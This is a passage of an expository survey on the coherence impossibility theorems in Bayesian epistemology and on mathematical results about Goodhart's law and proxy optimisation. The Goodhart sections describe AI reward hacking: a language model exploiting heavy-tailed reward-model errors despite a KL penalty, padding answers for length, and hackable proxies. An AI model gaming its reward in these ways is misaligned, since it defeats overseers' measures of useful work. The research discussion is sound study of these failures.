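A truth-conducive measure must therefore give the same score to every p below one half, and Olsson extends this to all other values by similar choices of r and p. The overlap measure passes this test, but only because two identical claims always score 1, so its score can't distinguish a probability of 0.56 from one of 0.999. The measure also fails in the villages example.

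### What the two proofs hold fixed

Neither Bovens and Hartmann's theorem nor Olsson's follows from the other. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed both the reliability of the sources and the joint probability of the claims, while Olsson holds only reliability fixed. Requiring equal joint probabilities would leave nothing to compare in his example, because the joint probability of two identical claims is p, the probability of either one. He argues that we should hold fixed only what can change without changing the coherence, and joint probability cannot.

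They also define reliability differently. A witness with r = 0.2 is 1.5 times as likely to name John if he is guilty as if he is innocent when there are two suspects, and 3.5 times as likely when there are ten. The witnesses are therefore more reliable with ten suspects by Bovens and Hartmann's definition. If we kept x fixed instead, whichever of two claims was more probable before two witnesses asserted it would always be more probable afterwards, and Olsson's reversal would disappear.

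Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, suggest that both theorems may result from the chosen definitions of reliability. They mention Shogenji's proposal to define reliability as the probability of reporting a claim that is true. They also report that Meijs found a definition under which two sets with the same joint probability never change places, though they don't claim it is a satisfactory account of reliability.

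This objection has some force against Olsson's theorem but little against Bovens and Hartmann's. In the village example, the witnesses in S and T are equally likely to report a true claim and equally likely to report a false one. Suppose they report a true claim 80% of the time. If they report a false one 8% of the time, the story is more likely to be true in T, but if that rate is 40%, it is more likely to be true in S. Under Shogenji's definition, all these witnesses are equally reliable, so the order still changes. To prevent this, a definition would have to treat witnesses who behave identically as unequally reliable because their villages have different residents.

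### Stories that cannot be ranked

Bovens and Hartmann present their theorem as a conflict between principles, and compare it to Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. They think the weakest principle is that we can always rank two sets of claims by coherence. Symptoms that all point to one disease clearly fit together better than symptoms that rarely occur together. But when some claims in a set support each other and others conflict, there may be no answer to whether that set is more coherent than another. The proof requires a ranking of S against T, so it fails if we refuse to rank them.

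Meijs and Douven object with a case in which most people would easily rank two sets of claims by coherence. One set says that this chair is brown, that electrons are negatively charged and that today is Thursday. The other says that this bird is black, that it is a crow and that it has a lifelong mate. The claims about the bird support each other, while those in the first set are unrelated. Meijs and Douven assign probabilities that make the two sets equally likely to be true before any reports. At some levels of reliability, the unrelated claims are more likely to be true after the reports than the claims about the bird. Anyone who refuses to rank two sets when the order of their probabilities depends on reliability must therefore say that the bird claims are no more coherent than the unrelated ones.

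Olsson, and Meijs and Douven, also point out a milder option. A measure could give S and T the same score, since truth-conduciveness only concerns sets that differ in coherence. This works for one pair, but the ties spread. Take a village U, where 5 residents fit all three descriptions, 25 fit two, 10 fit one and 60 fit none. T and U also change places, at an x of about 0.09, so the measure has to give them the same score too. S and U then have the same score as well, although the story is more likely to be true in U at every x. (U is simply S with five residents moved from fitting two descriptions to fitting none.)

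Enough small steps of this kind connect any two sets of three claims with the same joint probability, if none of the four groups is empty. A numerical measure that used ties to avoid every reversal would therefore have to give all these sets the same score. Refusing to rank is better because two sets that we can't compare with T may still be comparable with each other.

### Holding more things equal

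The usual defence is to lengthen the list of things that must be equal. Schupbach (2007), in *On the alleged impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, shows that this can work. He assumes that Shogenji's measure is correct and compares only sets that match in three respects: the product of the claims' separate probabilities, the probability of receiving all the reports, and how often the sources report true claims. For independent sources, Bayes's theorem says that

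P(all true | all reported) = P(all true) × P(report 1 | A₁) × … × P(report n | Aₙ) / P(all reported).

Everything on the right side of the equation except the joint probability, P(all true), is now fixed, so the probability after the reports rises and falls with P(all true). Shogenji's measure of coherence does too, because its denominator is also fixed. In this case, more coherence always means a higher probability of truth.

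*The Possibility of Coherentism and the Stringency of Ceteris Paribus Conditions* (Schupbach 2015) shows that coherence can vary under these conditions. Stefan Schubert had replied that it cannot, which would make the result empty. Schupbach starts with two independent claims, each with a probability of 0.5, whose sources report a true claim 75% of the time and a false one 25%. He then lowers the joint probability from 0.25 to 0.17 and changes the separate probabilities to about 0.29 and 0.87, so that all the conditions still hold. Coherence falls from 1 to 0.68, and the probability that both claims are true after the reports falls from 0.56 to 0.38.

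Schupbach's condition excludes pairs like S and T before we consider coherence at all. P(all reported) adds up every way the reports could have come about, including those in which some are mistaken, and S and T change places because they differ in those mistaken ways. Under the same conditions, plain joint probability is truth-conducive too, though nobody thinks it is a good measure of coherence. And a detective who knew the probability of receiving the reports could calculate the probability of the story directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Schubert with the general warning that each added condition makes truth-conduciveness easier to achieve, until it holds by definition.

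Schupbach claims only that Bovens and Hartmann hardly argued for their conditions, not that he has found the right ones. He has a good reply to Olsson's rule that we should hold fixed only what can change without affecting coherence. If we want to know whether diet affects lung cancer, we have to control for smoking, even though smoking affects what people eat. But the opposite rule, that we should hold fixed everything except coherence, is also wrong. Someone who studies whether depression changes body weight shouldn't hold diet fixed, because depression may change weight by changing diet. Schupbach concludes that the right rule lies between these two and that nobody has found it.

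Meijs and Douven prefer a simpler condition than equal joint probabilities. They require each claim in one set to be as probable as the matching claim in the other. They knew of no counterexample, but one is easy to construct. In both of the following sets, each of the three claims has a probability of 1/3.

| Probability that 0, 1, 2 or 3 claims are false | Shogenji | Overlap | All true after reports, x = 0.1 | All true after reports, x = 0.5 |
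|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125, 0.25, 0.125, 0.5 | 3.4 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.14 | 0.87 | 0.32 |

Both measures rank the set in the upper row as more coherent, but with good witnesses it is less likely to be true.

Michael Huemer requires both the joint probability and the separate probabilities to be equal. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article of the same name, he argues that the probability of a single claim has nothing to do with coherence and so belongs among the "other things" held equal. The theorem, he writes, can then no longer be proved. For sets of three claims, he is right that x can't change which set is more likely to be true. But familiar measures can then favour the wrong set. Suppose the probabilities of none, one, two or three falsehoods are 0.1, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.5 in one set, and 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4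 in the other. Every claim again has a probability of 1/3. The first set has the higher overlap, 0.20 against 0.17, and the higher Hartmann-Trpin coherence, 3.8 against 3.2. Shogenji's measure gives both sets the same score. Yet the first set is less likely to be true at every x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.2, its probability is 0.60, against 0.64 for the other.

This is because two of the claims in the first set are more often true together while the third is false. That makes pairs of claims fit together better, but it also creates more nearly right stories, which are the hardest to rule out when one witness may be mistaken.

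Reversals can occur again with four claims. In one set, the probabilities of zero to four falsehoods are 0.1, 0, 0.6, 0 and 0.3. In the other, they are 0.1, 0.15, 0, 0.75 and 0. The joint probabilities are equal, and each claim can have a probability of 0.4. The first set is more likely to be true at x = 0.1 (0.94 against 0.86) but slightly less likely at x = 0.7 (0.215 against 0.216). The second difference is tiny, but it is enough to rule out a guarantee. Huemer's condition therefore prevents reversals for triples but not for sets of four, just as equal joint probabilities prevented them for pairs but not for triples.

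### Coherence that depends on more than the claims

Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on the content of the reports. Two people independently asserting A gives A support that one person repeating it does not, although the content is the same. He concludes that coherentists should either let coherence depend on who made the reports or give up the claim that coherence always adds justification.

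The example of a repeated statement is right, but both proofs already exclude it, because someone who repeats a statement is not a second independent source. A coherentist can hold that coherence concerns content and counts as evidence only when the sources are independent. Huemer raised doubts about conditional independence in reply to his own earlier proof, but the weaker condition he prefers still allows conditionally independent witnesses, so the counterexamples remain.

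A measure of coherence could escape Bovens and Hartmann's proof only if it depended on how reliable the witnesses are. It could then rank S above T when the witnesses are poor and below T when they are good. But we would need to know how reliable the witnesses were before we could judge how well their stories fitted together. Olsson points out that coherentists wanted to use coherence when they did not know this, for instance to answer a sceptic who doubts all our memories. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that one of our clearest ideas about coherence is that it is a matter of content, and that a theory which gives this up may keep the word "coherence" but lose most of the concept's significance.

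Ted Poston replies that the problem lies in probability theory. He had argued that the proofs against BonJour don't carry over to Thagard's model of explanatory coherence, and one might hope that these theorems don't either. Olsson had already doubted that such a reply would work. Thagard thought that his model and probabilistic models could in principle be translated into each other. He also saw no clear way to define a degree of coherence in his model, and doubted that we can quantify a statement like "Darwin's theory is more coherent than creationism".

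The example of the villages gives a more direct reason for doubt. The probability that the two stories are true depends on the witnesses, whatever method is used to rank the stories. Any ranking based on content alone, including one from a computer model of explanation, will therefore be wrong for some witnesses. Poston could reply that being justified is different from being probably true. That would protect coherence as a source of justification but give up the claim that coherence is a guide to truth in the sense of these theorems.

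### Agreement as evidence about the witnesses

In 2007 Olsson and Schubert proposed that even if more coherence doesn't guarantee more truth, it might show that the sources are reliable. They call a measure *reliability conducive* if a higher degree of coherence always means a higher probability that the sources are reliable. In the most basic case, Shogenji's measure is reliability conducive, and so are several measures built on a recipe by Douven and Meijs.

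Olsson's line-up shows why. After both witnesses have asserted A, the probability that a given one of them is reliable is

r(r + (1 − r)p) / [(r + (1 − r)p)² + (1 − r)²p(1 − p)].

For any r between 0 and 1, the probability that a given witness is reliable rises as p falls, so there is no lowest point for a critic to exploit. With r = 0.2, going from two suspects to ten raises it from 0.23 to 0.41 but lowers the probability that the witnesses named the right person from 0.69 to 0.58. People who are guessing will often be right by luck when there are two suspects but rarely when there are ten. Agreement with ten suspects is therefore stronger evidence that the witnesses are reliable, even though we are less sure of the culprit.

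This explains much of the appeal of Lewis's argument. Striking agreement is a sign of reliable witnesses, and people easily confuse this with the claim that more striking agreement makes the story more probable. But the guarantee is limited. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schubert proved in 2012 that no measure of coherence is reliability conducive in general.

Roche has proved a weaker positive result, that each claim in a set is more probable if we assume the set is coherent than if we don't. The result does not compare more coherent sets with less coherent ones. The increase in probability may also be small, and Roche thinks coherentists should take little comfort from it.

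Lydia McGrew suggests that philosophers should measure whether evidence coheres *for* a hypothesis, rather than whether the pieces of evidence cohere with one another. Evidence coheres for a hypothesis when the pieces together make it more probable and every piece contributes. A detective who hears about John's gun, his bank deposit and his presence at the scene cares less about whether all three statements are true than about whether John committed the robbery.

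That guarantee has no exceptions, but it comes from the definition, which already requires the evidence to raise the hypothesis's probability. McGrew's account plausibly describes what detectives look for, but they can't use it to judge from the stories alone which of two suspects is more likely to be guilty, because they first have to work out how strongly the evidence supports each hypothesis. Lewis wanted more than such a comparison. According to Olsson, Lewis needed high coherence to make a story highly probable however slightly reliable its sources were, because he thought we can't know how reliable our own memories are.

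## Proofs about correlation, selection and optimisation

In Olsson's line-up, adding suspects could make the witnesses more likely to be reliable and their claim less likely to be true, even though reliable witnesses are more often right. People reason in a similar way whenever they trust a measure because it tracks something that in turn tracks the target.

### Chains of correlation and support

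A university that wants good scientists can't directly observe how good they are, so it looks at the impact of their work. Impact is also hard to observe, so it counts citations. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this as an example of a proxy for a proxy. Suppose citations correlate with impact at 0.7, and impact correlates with being a good scientist at 0.7, using Pearson correlation, which is calculated from the values and not only their ranks. Citations and being a good scientist could still be uncorrelated.

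If X correlates with Y at a, and Y with Z at b, the correlation between X and Z can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

When a and b are positive, the lower limit is above zero only if a² + b² is greater than 1. If both are 0.7, the sum of squares is 0.98, so the correlation between X and Z could be anything from −0.02 to 1. If both are 0.8, the correlation is at least 0.28. Longer chains need stronger links to guarantee a positive correlation, and four links of 0.9 are not enough. A correlation is the cosine of an angle, and 0.9 corresponds to about 26 degrees. Four such angles can add up to about 103 degrees, and the cosine becomes negative past 90 degrees.

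In Manheim's basketball example, height and coordination contribute separately to a player's skill, so both can correlate with skill even though taller people tend to be less coordinated.

The chain does hold if X carries no information about Z once we know Y. In the simplest (linear) case, the correlation between X and Z is then the product of the other two correlations, here 0.49. The university would have to assume that it can learn nothing about a scientist from citations beyond the impact of the work. That would be false if, among scientists with equal impact, the worse ones collected more citations by promoting themselves. Medical researchers call a related failure the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a marker associated with longer survival but still shortens lives.

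Philosophers of science met the same problem in the theory of confirmation. In 1945 Carl Hempel proposed that evidence which confirms a hypothesis also confirms everything the hypothesis entails, a rule he called the *special consequence condition*. Rudolf Carnap argued in 1950 that the rule fails if "confirms" means "raises the probability of". Suppose someone draws a card from a full pack and tells us only that it is red. The probability that it is the ace of hearts doubles, from 1/52 to 1/26. If the card is the ace of hearts, it follows that the card is either the ace of hearts or black. But the probability that it is either the ace of hearts or black falls from 27/52 (0.52) to 1/26 (0.04), because we have ruled out all the black cards.

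One statement can entail another and still correlate with it only weakly. "Red" correlates with "ace of hearts" at 0.14, and "ace of hearts" correlates with the longer statement at 0.13. The squares add up to only 0.04, so these correlations don't guarantee a positive correlation between "red" and the longer statement, which is in fact −0.96. Support, like correlation, passes along the chain if the evidence bears on the conclusion only through the hypothesis in the middle. The cards don't meet this condition, since a card that isn't the ace of hearts makes the longer statement true if it is black and false if it is red.

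### Picking the highest scores

Selecting on a measure can give disappointing results even when the measure correlates directly with its target. In the simplest model, the measure equals the target plus *noise*, which is anything else that affects the measure.

Take an exam in which a pupil's score is ability plus luck. Ability averages 100 and luck averages 0. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10, and they are independent. If a pupil scores 130, how able is she? Ability and luck vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of the 30 extra points, and her expected ability is 115. If she sits another exam with fresh luck, her expected score is also 115. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. The general formula for normal distributions is

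expected target = average + ρ² × (score − average),

where ρ is the correlation between measure and target. In the exam ρ is 0.71 and ρ² is 0.5.

Selection therefore works in this model, though expected ability rises less than expected score. The best of 100 pupils has an expected score of 135 and an expected ability of 118. For the best of 10,000, the figures are 154 and 127. *Photons = Tokens* (2026), a speculative paper that compares AI with physics, uses the same model and calls the part of the gain in score that comes from noise "pure gaming". That term is misleading, because the pupils aren't gaming anything, and selecting the top score simply favours pupils who were lucky.

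Here, expected ability always rises with the score. The higher scorer of two random pupils is the abler one 75% of the time, so a higher score indicates greater ability in most cases but does not guarantee it.

Anyone who knows the model can avoid the disappointment by halving each pupil's distance from the average, which doesn't change which pupil comes first. But *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a case in which correcting for noise does change the choice. The target has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is always exactly 10 too high or 10 too low, with equal probability. An option that measures 12 almost certainly has a target value of 2, and one that measures −7 almost certainly has a target value of 3, so the second is the better choice. The correction depends on knowing how the noise behaves, and Demski and Garrabrant warn that we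 can trust it only if reality is among the possibilities we considered.

### Noise with heavy tails

Selecting people by exam score works partly because extreme luck is rare under a normal distribution. A very high score is much more likely to come from considerable ability and considerable luck together than from enormous luck alone. A *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, has a tail that shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. If the noise is heavy-tailed and the target isn't, a very high score usually comes from one huge error.

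To see the mechanism, now suppose the exam involves no luck, so scores equal ability, except that a clerk mistakenly adds 1,000 points to one paper in every thousand, regardless of who wrote it.

| Pupils selected | Share whose scores are mistakes | Average ability |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.1% | 100 |
| Above 110 | 0.6% | 115.2 |
| Above 120 | 4% | 122.7 |
| Above 130 | 43% | 118.9 |
| Above 140 | 97% | 101.3 |

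Stricter selection helps at first. But able pupils become rare much faster than mistakes do, and above 140 the school is choosing almost at random. (These errors all have the same size, so they are not heavy-tailed in the strict sense, but over this range they have the same effect.)

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result that, as the threshold rises, the expected target of the cases above it returns to the population average, so the gain from selection disappears. The proof assumes that the noise is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, and that the target has a finite average. They also prove that the expected target rises without limit if the noise is independent, its tail thins out faster than any exponential curve, as a normal distribution's does, and the target has no upper limit.

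The same problem affects a common safeguard in AI. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly on a learned reward, and penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The usual measure of that distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which depends on how much more or less likely each answer has become. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty gives no guarantee if the reward has heavy-tailed errors. A model could answer as before, except that one answer in a million earns a mistaken reward of 100 million. This raises the average reward by 100 without making the answers more useful. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, answers with such rewards were not extremely rare to begin with, so making them slightly more common adds almost nothing to the penalty. The theorem shows that such behaviour is possible, not that training will produce it,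 and the two reward models that the researchers examined seemed to have light tails.

### Noise that depends on the target

All the guarantees so far assume that the noise is independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. If target and noise are both normal, then at high scores each extra point of score raises the expected target by

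(a + c) / (a + b + 2c),

where a is the variance of the target, b is the variance of the noise and c is their covariance, which is negative if the noise tends to be high when the target is low. For the exam, a and b are equal and c is 0, which gives one half as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that dependence does not change the kind of outcome when both are normal. But they assume that the target varies more than the noise, which keeps a + c above zero. Without that assumption the sign can change. If a is 1, b is 9 and c is −2, each extra point of score lowers the expected target by a sixth of a point. This could happen if weak job applicants exaggerated so much more than strong ones that they looked better on paper.

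Selecting harder on a measure can stop raising the target even when the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of the target. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample. In the exam version, luck has a standard deviation of 20 for pupils with an ability between 90 and 110, and everyone else's score equals their ability. At very high thresholds, nearly all the top scorers are very lucky pupils from the middle band. Kwa and colleagues state that expected ability returns to the average, 100. It actually approaches 110, because pupils at the top of the band need the least luck to reach the threshold. The counterexample still works, since expected ability stops rising.

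El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the expected target can fall without limit as the threshold rises. In their example, the noise averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but its tail is heavier where the target is lower.

They also simulated a site that recommends content to a user who becomes attached to whatever the site has already shown. The measure underestimates how attached the user becomes. Across 100,000 randomly drawn recommendation algorithms, the measure and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The algorithm with the highest measure scored 986 on the target, compared with 56,539 for the algorithm that did best on the target.

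### Absent, benign, weak and strong versions of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify such outcomes by the correlation between measure and target among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if that correlation falls to about zero and strong if it becomes negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi look mainly at the expected value of the target instead, and add a benign version.

| Outcome | What happens as the threshold rises (2025 definitions) | Example |
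|---|---|---|
| Absent | The correlation stays positive and the expected target approaches its maximum | Target and noise both follow power laws, and the target has the heavier tail |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected target still approaches its maximum | Target and noise are normal and independent |
| Weak | The expected target stays below some level short of its maximum | The target lies between 0 and 1 and the noise is exponential |
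| Strong | The expected target falls to its minimum | The noise is heavy-tailed and largest where the target is lowest |

Goodhart's law does not apply if the target has a heavier tail than the error, because extreme scores then come from extreme values of the target. For example, a publisher whose books sell anywhere from a hundred to ten million copies can trust its highest sales forecast if its forecasting errors are much less extreme than the sales.

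Among pupils who score above 150 on the exam, nearly all scores are close to 150 while ability still varies a good deal, so the two are only weakly correlated within this group. The exam still worked, because the whole group is far abler than average. In the 2024 paper, this counted as a very weak Goodhart's law. The newer definition is more useful to someone who cares about the target, because a low correlation among the people selected is little evidence of whether selecting them was a good idea.

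In the weak case, suppose the noise is exponential with a mean of 0.5. Once the threshold passes 1, the highest possible target, every selected case needs some noise to reach it. When exponential noise exceeds a given level, the amount by which it exceeds that level has the same distribution whatever the level is. Raising the threshold further therefore selects only for more noise, and the expected target stays at 0.66 whether the threshold is 2 or 20.

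If the noise follows a power law instead, the expected target rises, then falls and ends at the average of 0.5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this effect strong because the correlation becomes negative along the way, but by the 2025 definitions it is weak because the target never approaches its minimum. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also give a rough limit on how selective one should be with this kind of noise. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates can be harmful. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

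In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong example, the target follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the noise tends to be larger when the target is lower. With one choice of their parameters, the cases that score above 20 have an expected target of only about 0.0025. The target falls faster when the noise has a lighter tail, because very large errors are then so unlikely that nearly all of them occur where the target is close to zero.

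### Four kinds of failure

These theorems describe what happens to the target without saying where the noise comes from. Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by their cause instead.

*Regressional* failure occurs because selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the target. This is why people chosen for their top exam scores can disappoint. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this failure as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

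In *extremal* failure, selection leads to cases unlike those in which people first observed the correlation. The relationship may have been only an approximation, like a straight line that fits a gentle curve well over a short range, or it may change in the new cases. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings no longer indicate how much damage to expect.

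*Causal* failure requires someone to intervene. Demski and Garrabrant's example is a person who carries an umbrella to make it rain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a less obvious case. Longer answers are better because informative answers tend to be long, but a model that learns to write at length doesn't improve the quality of its answers. An intervention can also make a measure less predictive of the target while improving the target. If a teacher trains pupils in exam technique, their results on two different tests may both improve, but one result will probably predict the other less well than before.

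*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own aims. The usual example, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legendary, is a reward that British authorities in India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and there were more cobras at the end than at the start.

The four kinds often occur together. Demski and Garrabrant think they tend to appear in order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. If this is right, someone who has corrected for regression to the mean and sees the measure working well has little evidence about the other three kinds.

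The classification helps with choosing a remedy but not with predicting the damage. Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional failure has normal noise, so the target keeps rising. The clerk's mistakes are also regressional, because nobody intervened and the relationship between ability and scores never changed. But they wiped out almost the whole gain.

### Proxies that cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked whether any proxy can be optimised without limit and without risk when an agent learns from rewards. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. They call a proxy reward *hackable* if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks it lower. An *unhackable* proxy has no such pair. This is nearly a guarantee that the true reward rises whenever the proxy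 does, but it also allows the true reward to stay level.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It sometimes scores a better and a worse plan the same, but it never prefers the worse one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the robot can safely treat them as equal. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the robot would wrongly prefer cleaning the other two rooms (worth 2.5 together) to cleaning the kitchen alone.

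The safe cases depend on the robot either always cleaning a given room or never cleaning it. Suppose it can also decide by tossing a coin, and its proxy is the earlier one that ignores the kitchen. A policy of always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true value. A policy of cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The second policy scores higher on the proxy but has lower true value, so the proxy is hackable after all.

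Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action. If policies were points on a map, with the true reward increasing to the north and the proxy to the north-east, a step east and slightly south would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Such steps are impossible only if both increase in exactly the same direction.

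For any true reward and any finite list of policies that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. Restricting the agent to near-optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't guarantee such a proxy, because the agent can still change its policy in a way that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single bad pair makes a proxy hackable, even if the loss is tiny or the agent would never encounter that pair. The coherence theorems use a similarly strict standard, and in both cases a measure that fails it loses the guarantee but may still be useful. Unhackability also isn't transitive. A proxy that rewards everything equally never conflicts with any true reward, so it is unhackable with respect to both of two opposite rewards, even though those two conflict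 with each other.

### When a proxy leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy that covers only some of the features people care about, when all the features compete for limited resources. It proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could reduce an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to increase a feature in the proxy, which would raise the proxy.

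Their example is a site that recommends content and has four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1 each and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If an optimiser raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two, the proxy rises throughout. The total first rises to 20, the highest possible, when all four features are at 5. It then falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, when revenue and engagement reach 7.1 each and the other two reach 0.

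Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit if two conditions hold. The first is that an omitted feature can fall far enough. The second is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or bad state. The second condition typically holds when each further improvement in a feature is worth less, or requires giving up more, than the last.

They also prove that an incomplete proxy is safe in two cases. In the first, the optimiser can't change the omitted features, so any gain in the proxy is a gain in total value, provided the proxy values its own features correctly. In the second, people keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the features that currently matter most for the resources those features use. For the site, these are revenue and engagement until all four features reach 5, when optimisation should stop. The second result requires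 an optimiser that wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people update the proxy. It also requires people to know which features matter most at each moment, which may be the hardest part if they left features out because they couldn't measure them.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a more recent proof by Wang and Huang that an agent judged on a limited number of qualities must invest too little in the rest. The paper describes the shared finding of this literature as a gap between proxy and target that widens as pressure increases. Even in the exam example, the gap between expected score and expected ability grows from 18 points with 100 pupils to 27 with 10,000. Ability also rises, so a widening gap doesn't show that the target is getting worse.

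A proxy can also fail when it includes everything that matters but weights it slightly wrongly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either keep a means, such as money, or use it to reach an end. Reaching the end brings a large reward, but the agent then needs a very long time before it can do so again. If the proxy gives even a small reward for having the means, the agent gets the highest average proxy reward by keeping the means forever and never reaching the end. A small error in the proxy can therefore cause a large loss.

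### Optimising less

If we can't make either the proxy or the optimiser's access to the world safe, the remaining option is to optimise less. In the clerk's exam, a school that admitted everyone above 120 did better than one that admitted only those above 140. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly concludes that when AI systems have incompletely specified objectives, sufficiently capable optimisers lead to catastrophe, while less capable ones can still bring gains.

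Demski and Garrabrant discuss Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, a method with a provable limit on the error. It takes a set of options that people trust on average, such as the plans competent humans would propose, ranks them by the proxy, and picks one at random from the top fraction f. If the proxy overestimates the options in the original set by at most c on average, it overestimates the chosen option by at most c/f on average. The worst case is when all the overestimation is in the top fraction. With an average error of 0.1, choosing from the top 10% gives an expected error of at most 1, and choosing from the top 1% gives at most 10.

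The limit holds for any distribution of errors, so it needs no assumption about tails or independence. But someone has to supply the trusted set and a value for c, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that no one knows where these should come from in general. They also warn that reducing f will seem to improve the results, possibly until a sudden failure.

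## Computer simulations of reasoners who rely on coherence

Bovens and Hartmann needed only one pair of villages to prove their theorem. The theorem doesn't show how often someone who trusts the more coherent story will go wrong, which could be once in a million comparisons or nearly half the time. A simulation can estimate this by drawing many cases at random and counting how often the more coherent one is also more probable, or true, though the estimate depends on which cases it draws.

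In Olsson's line-up example, how often higher coherence goes with a higher probability of truth depends strongly on the range of line-ups compared. Suppose each witness has a 20% chance of being reliable, and we compare every pair of line-ups with between 2 and 10 suspects. The larger line-up always has the higher Shogenji coherence, but the witnesses are more likely to be right about it in only 14 of the 36 pairs (39%). If we compare line-ups of between 10 and 100 suspects instead, the witnesses are more likely to be right about the larger one in every pair.

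### Coherence as a rule of thumb

Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, accepted the impossibility theorems but argued that coherence can still be a fallible sign of probability. The paper found that, on several of the familiar measures, more coherence goes with a higher probability in most situations but not all. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, then defined a degree of truth-conduciveness to compare the measures as rules of thumb for people who know only some of the relevant probabilities. The measures differ more as people learn more. When people know very little, all the measures work about equally well, and so does the prior probability of the claims. This result is mixed for coherentists, because it gives no reason to prefer a coherent story to one that was more probable to begin with.

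David Glass, who co-invented the overlap measure, also tested it on choosing between rival explanations. *Coherence, Explanation, and Hypothesis Selection* describes the simulation, which he first published in 2012. In each trial, the computer randomly set the prior probabilities of several hypotheses and how likely each one made a piece of evidence. It then picked one hypothesis as the true one, in line with the priors, and used that hypothesis to determine whether the evidence appeared. Each measure was used to choose the hypothesis that scored highest on it. Over ten million trials, choosing by the overlap between hypothesis and evidence picked the true hypothesis nearly as often as choosing the most probable hypothesis, which no method can beat on average if the priors are correct. Overlap did better than all the other measures, including choosing the hypothesis that makes the evidence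 most likely.

An example shows how choosing by overlap can be almost as accurate as choosing the most probable diagnosis. A patient has a cough. Before learning of the cough, a doctor gives a cold a probability of 0.5, flu 0.3 and everything else 0.2. The probability of a cough is 0.5 given a cold, 0.8 given flu and 0.1 given anything else. After the doctor learns of the cough, the probability of a cold is 0.49 and that of flu is 0.47, so a cold is the most probable diagnosis. The overlap with the cough is 0.33 for a cold and 0.42 for flu, so a doctor who goes by overlap would choose flu. That is the wrong choice, but it is only two percentage points less likely to be correct.

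Overlap favours flu because it gives extra weight to how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence. This helps when the priors are wrong. If the doctor's prior had been five points too high for a cold and five points too low for flu, flu would have been the more probable diagnosis. In Glass's simulation, overlap picked the true hypothesis more often than the most-probable rule did once the errors in the priors were large enough.

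The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that this advantage shrinks rapidly as the sample grows. Glass had given the measures only one piece of evidence per trial. Glass agrees, and adds that with larger samples overlap tracks the truth less closely even when the priors are correct. This is probably because any particular long series of observations is very improbable, so the probability of "hypothesis or evidence" is almost the same as the probability of the hypothesis. The overlap then nearly equals the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, and the priors have almost no effect on the ranking. Glass has since proposed a different measure.

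### Telling true stories from false ones

In a harder test of coherence, Hartmann and Trpin asked how well it separates sets of true claims from sets that contain a falsehood. Their simulation has five steps.

1. The computer creates up to 100 possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could be, and gives each a random probability.
2. For each of two to seven claims, it picks at random the worlds in which the claim is true. It does the same for one item of evidence per claim.
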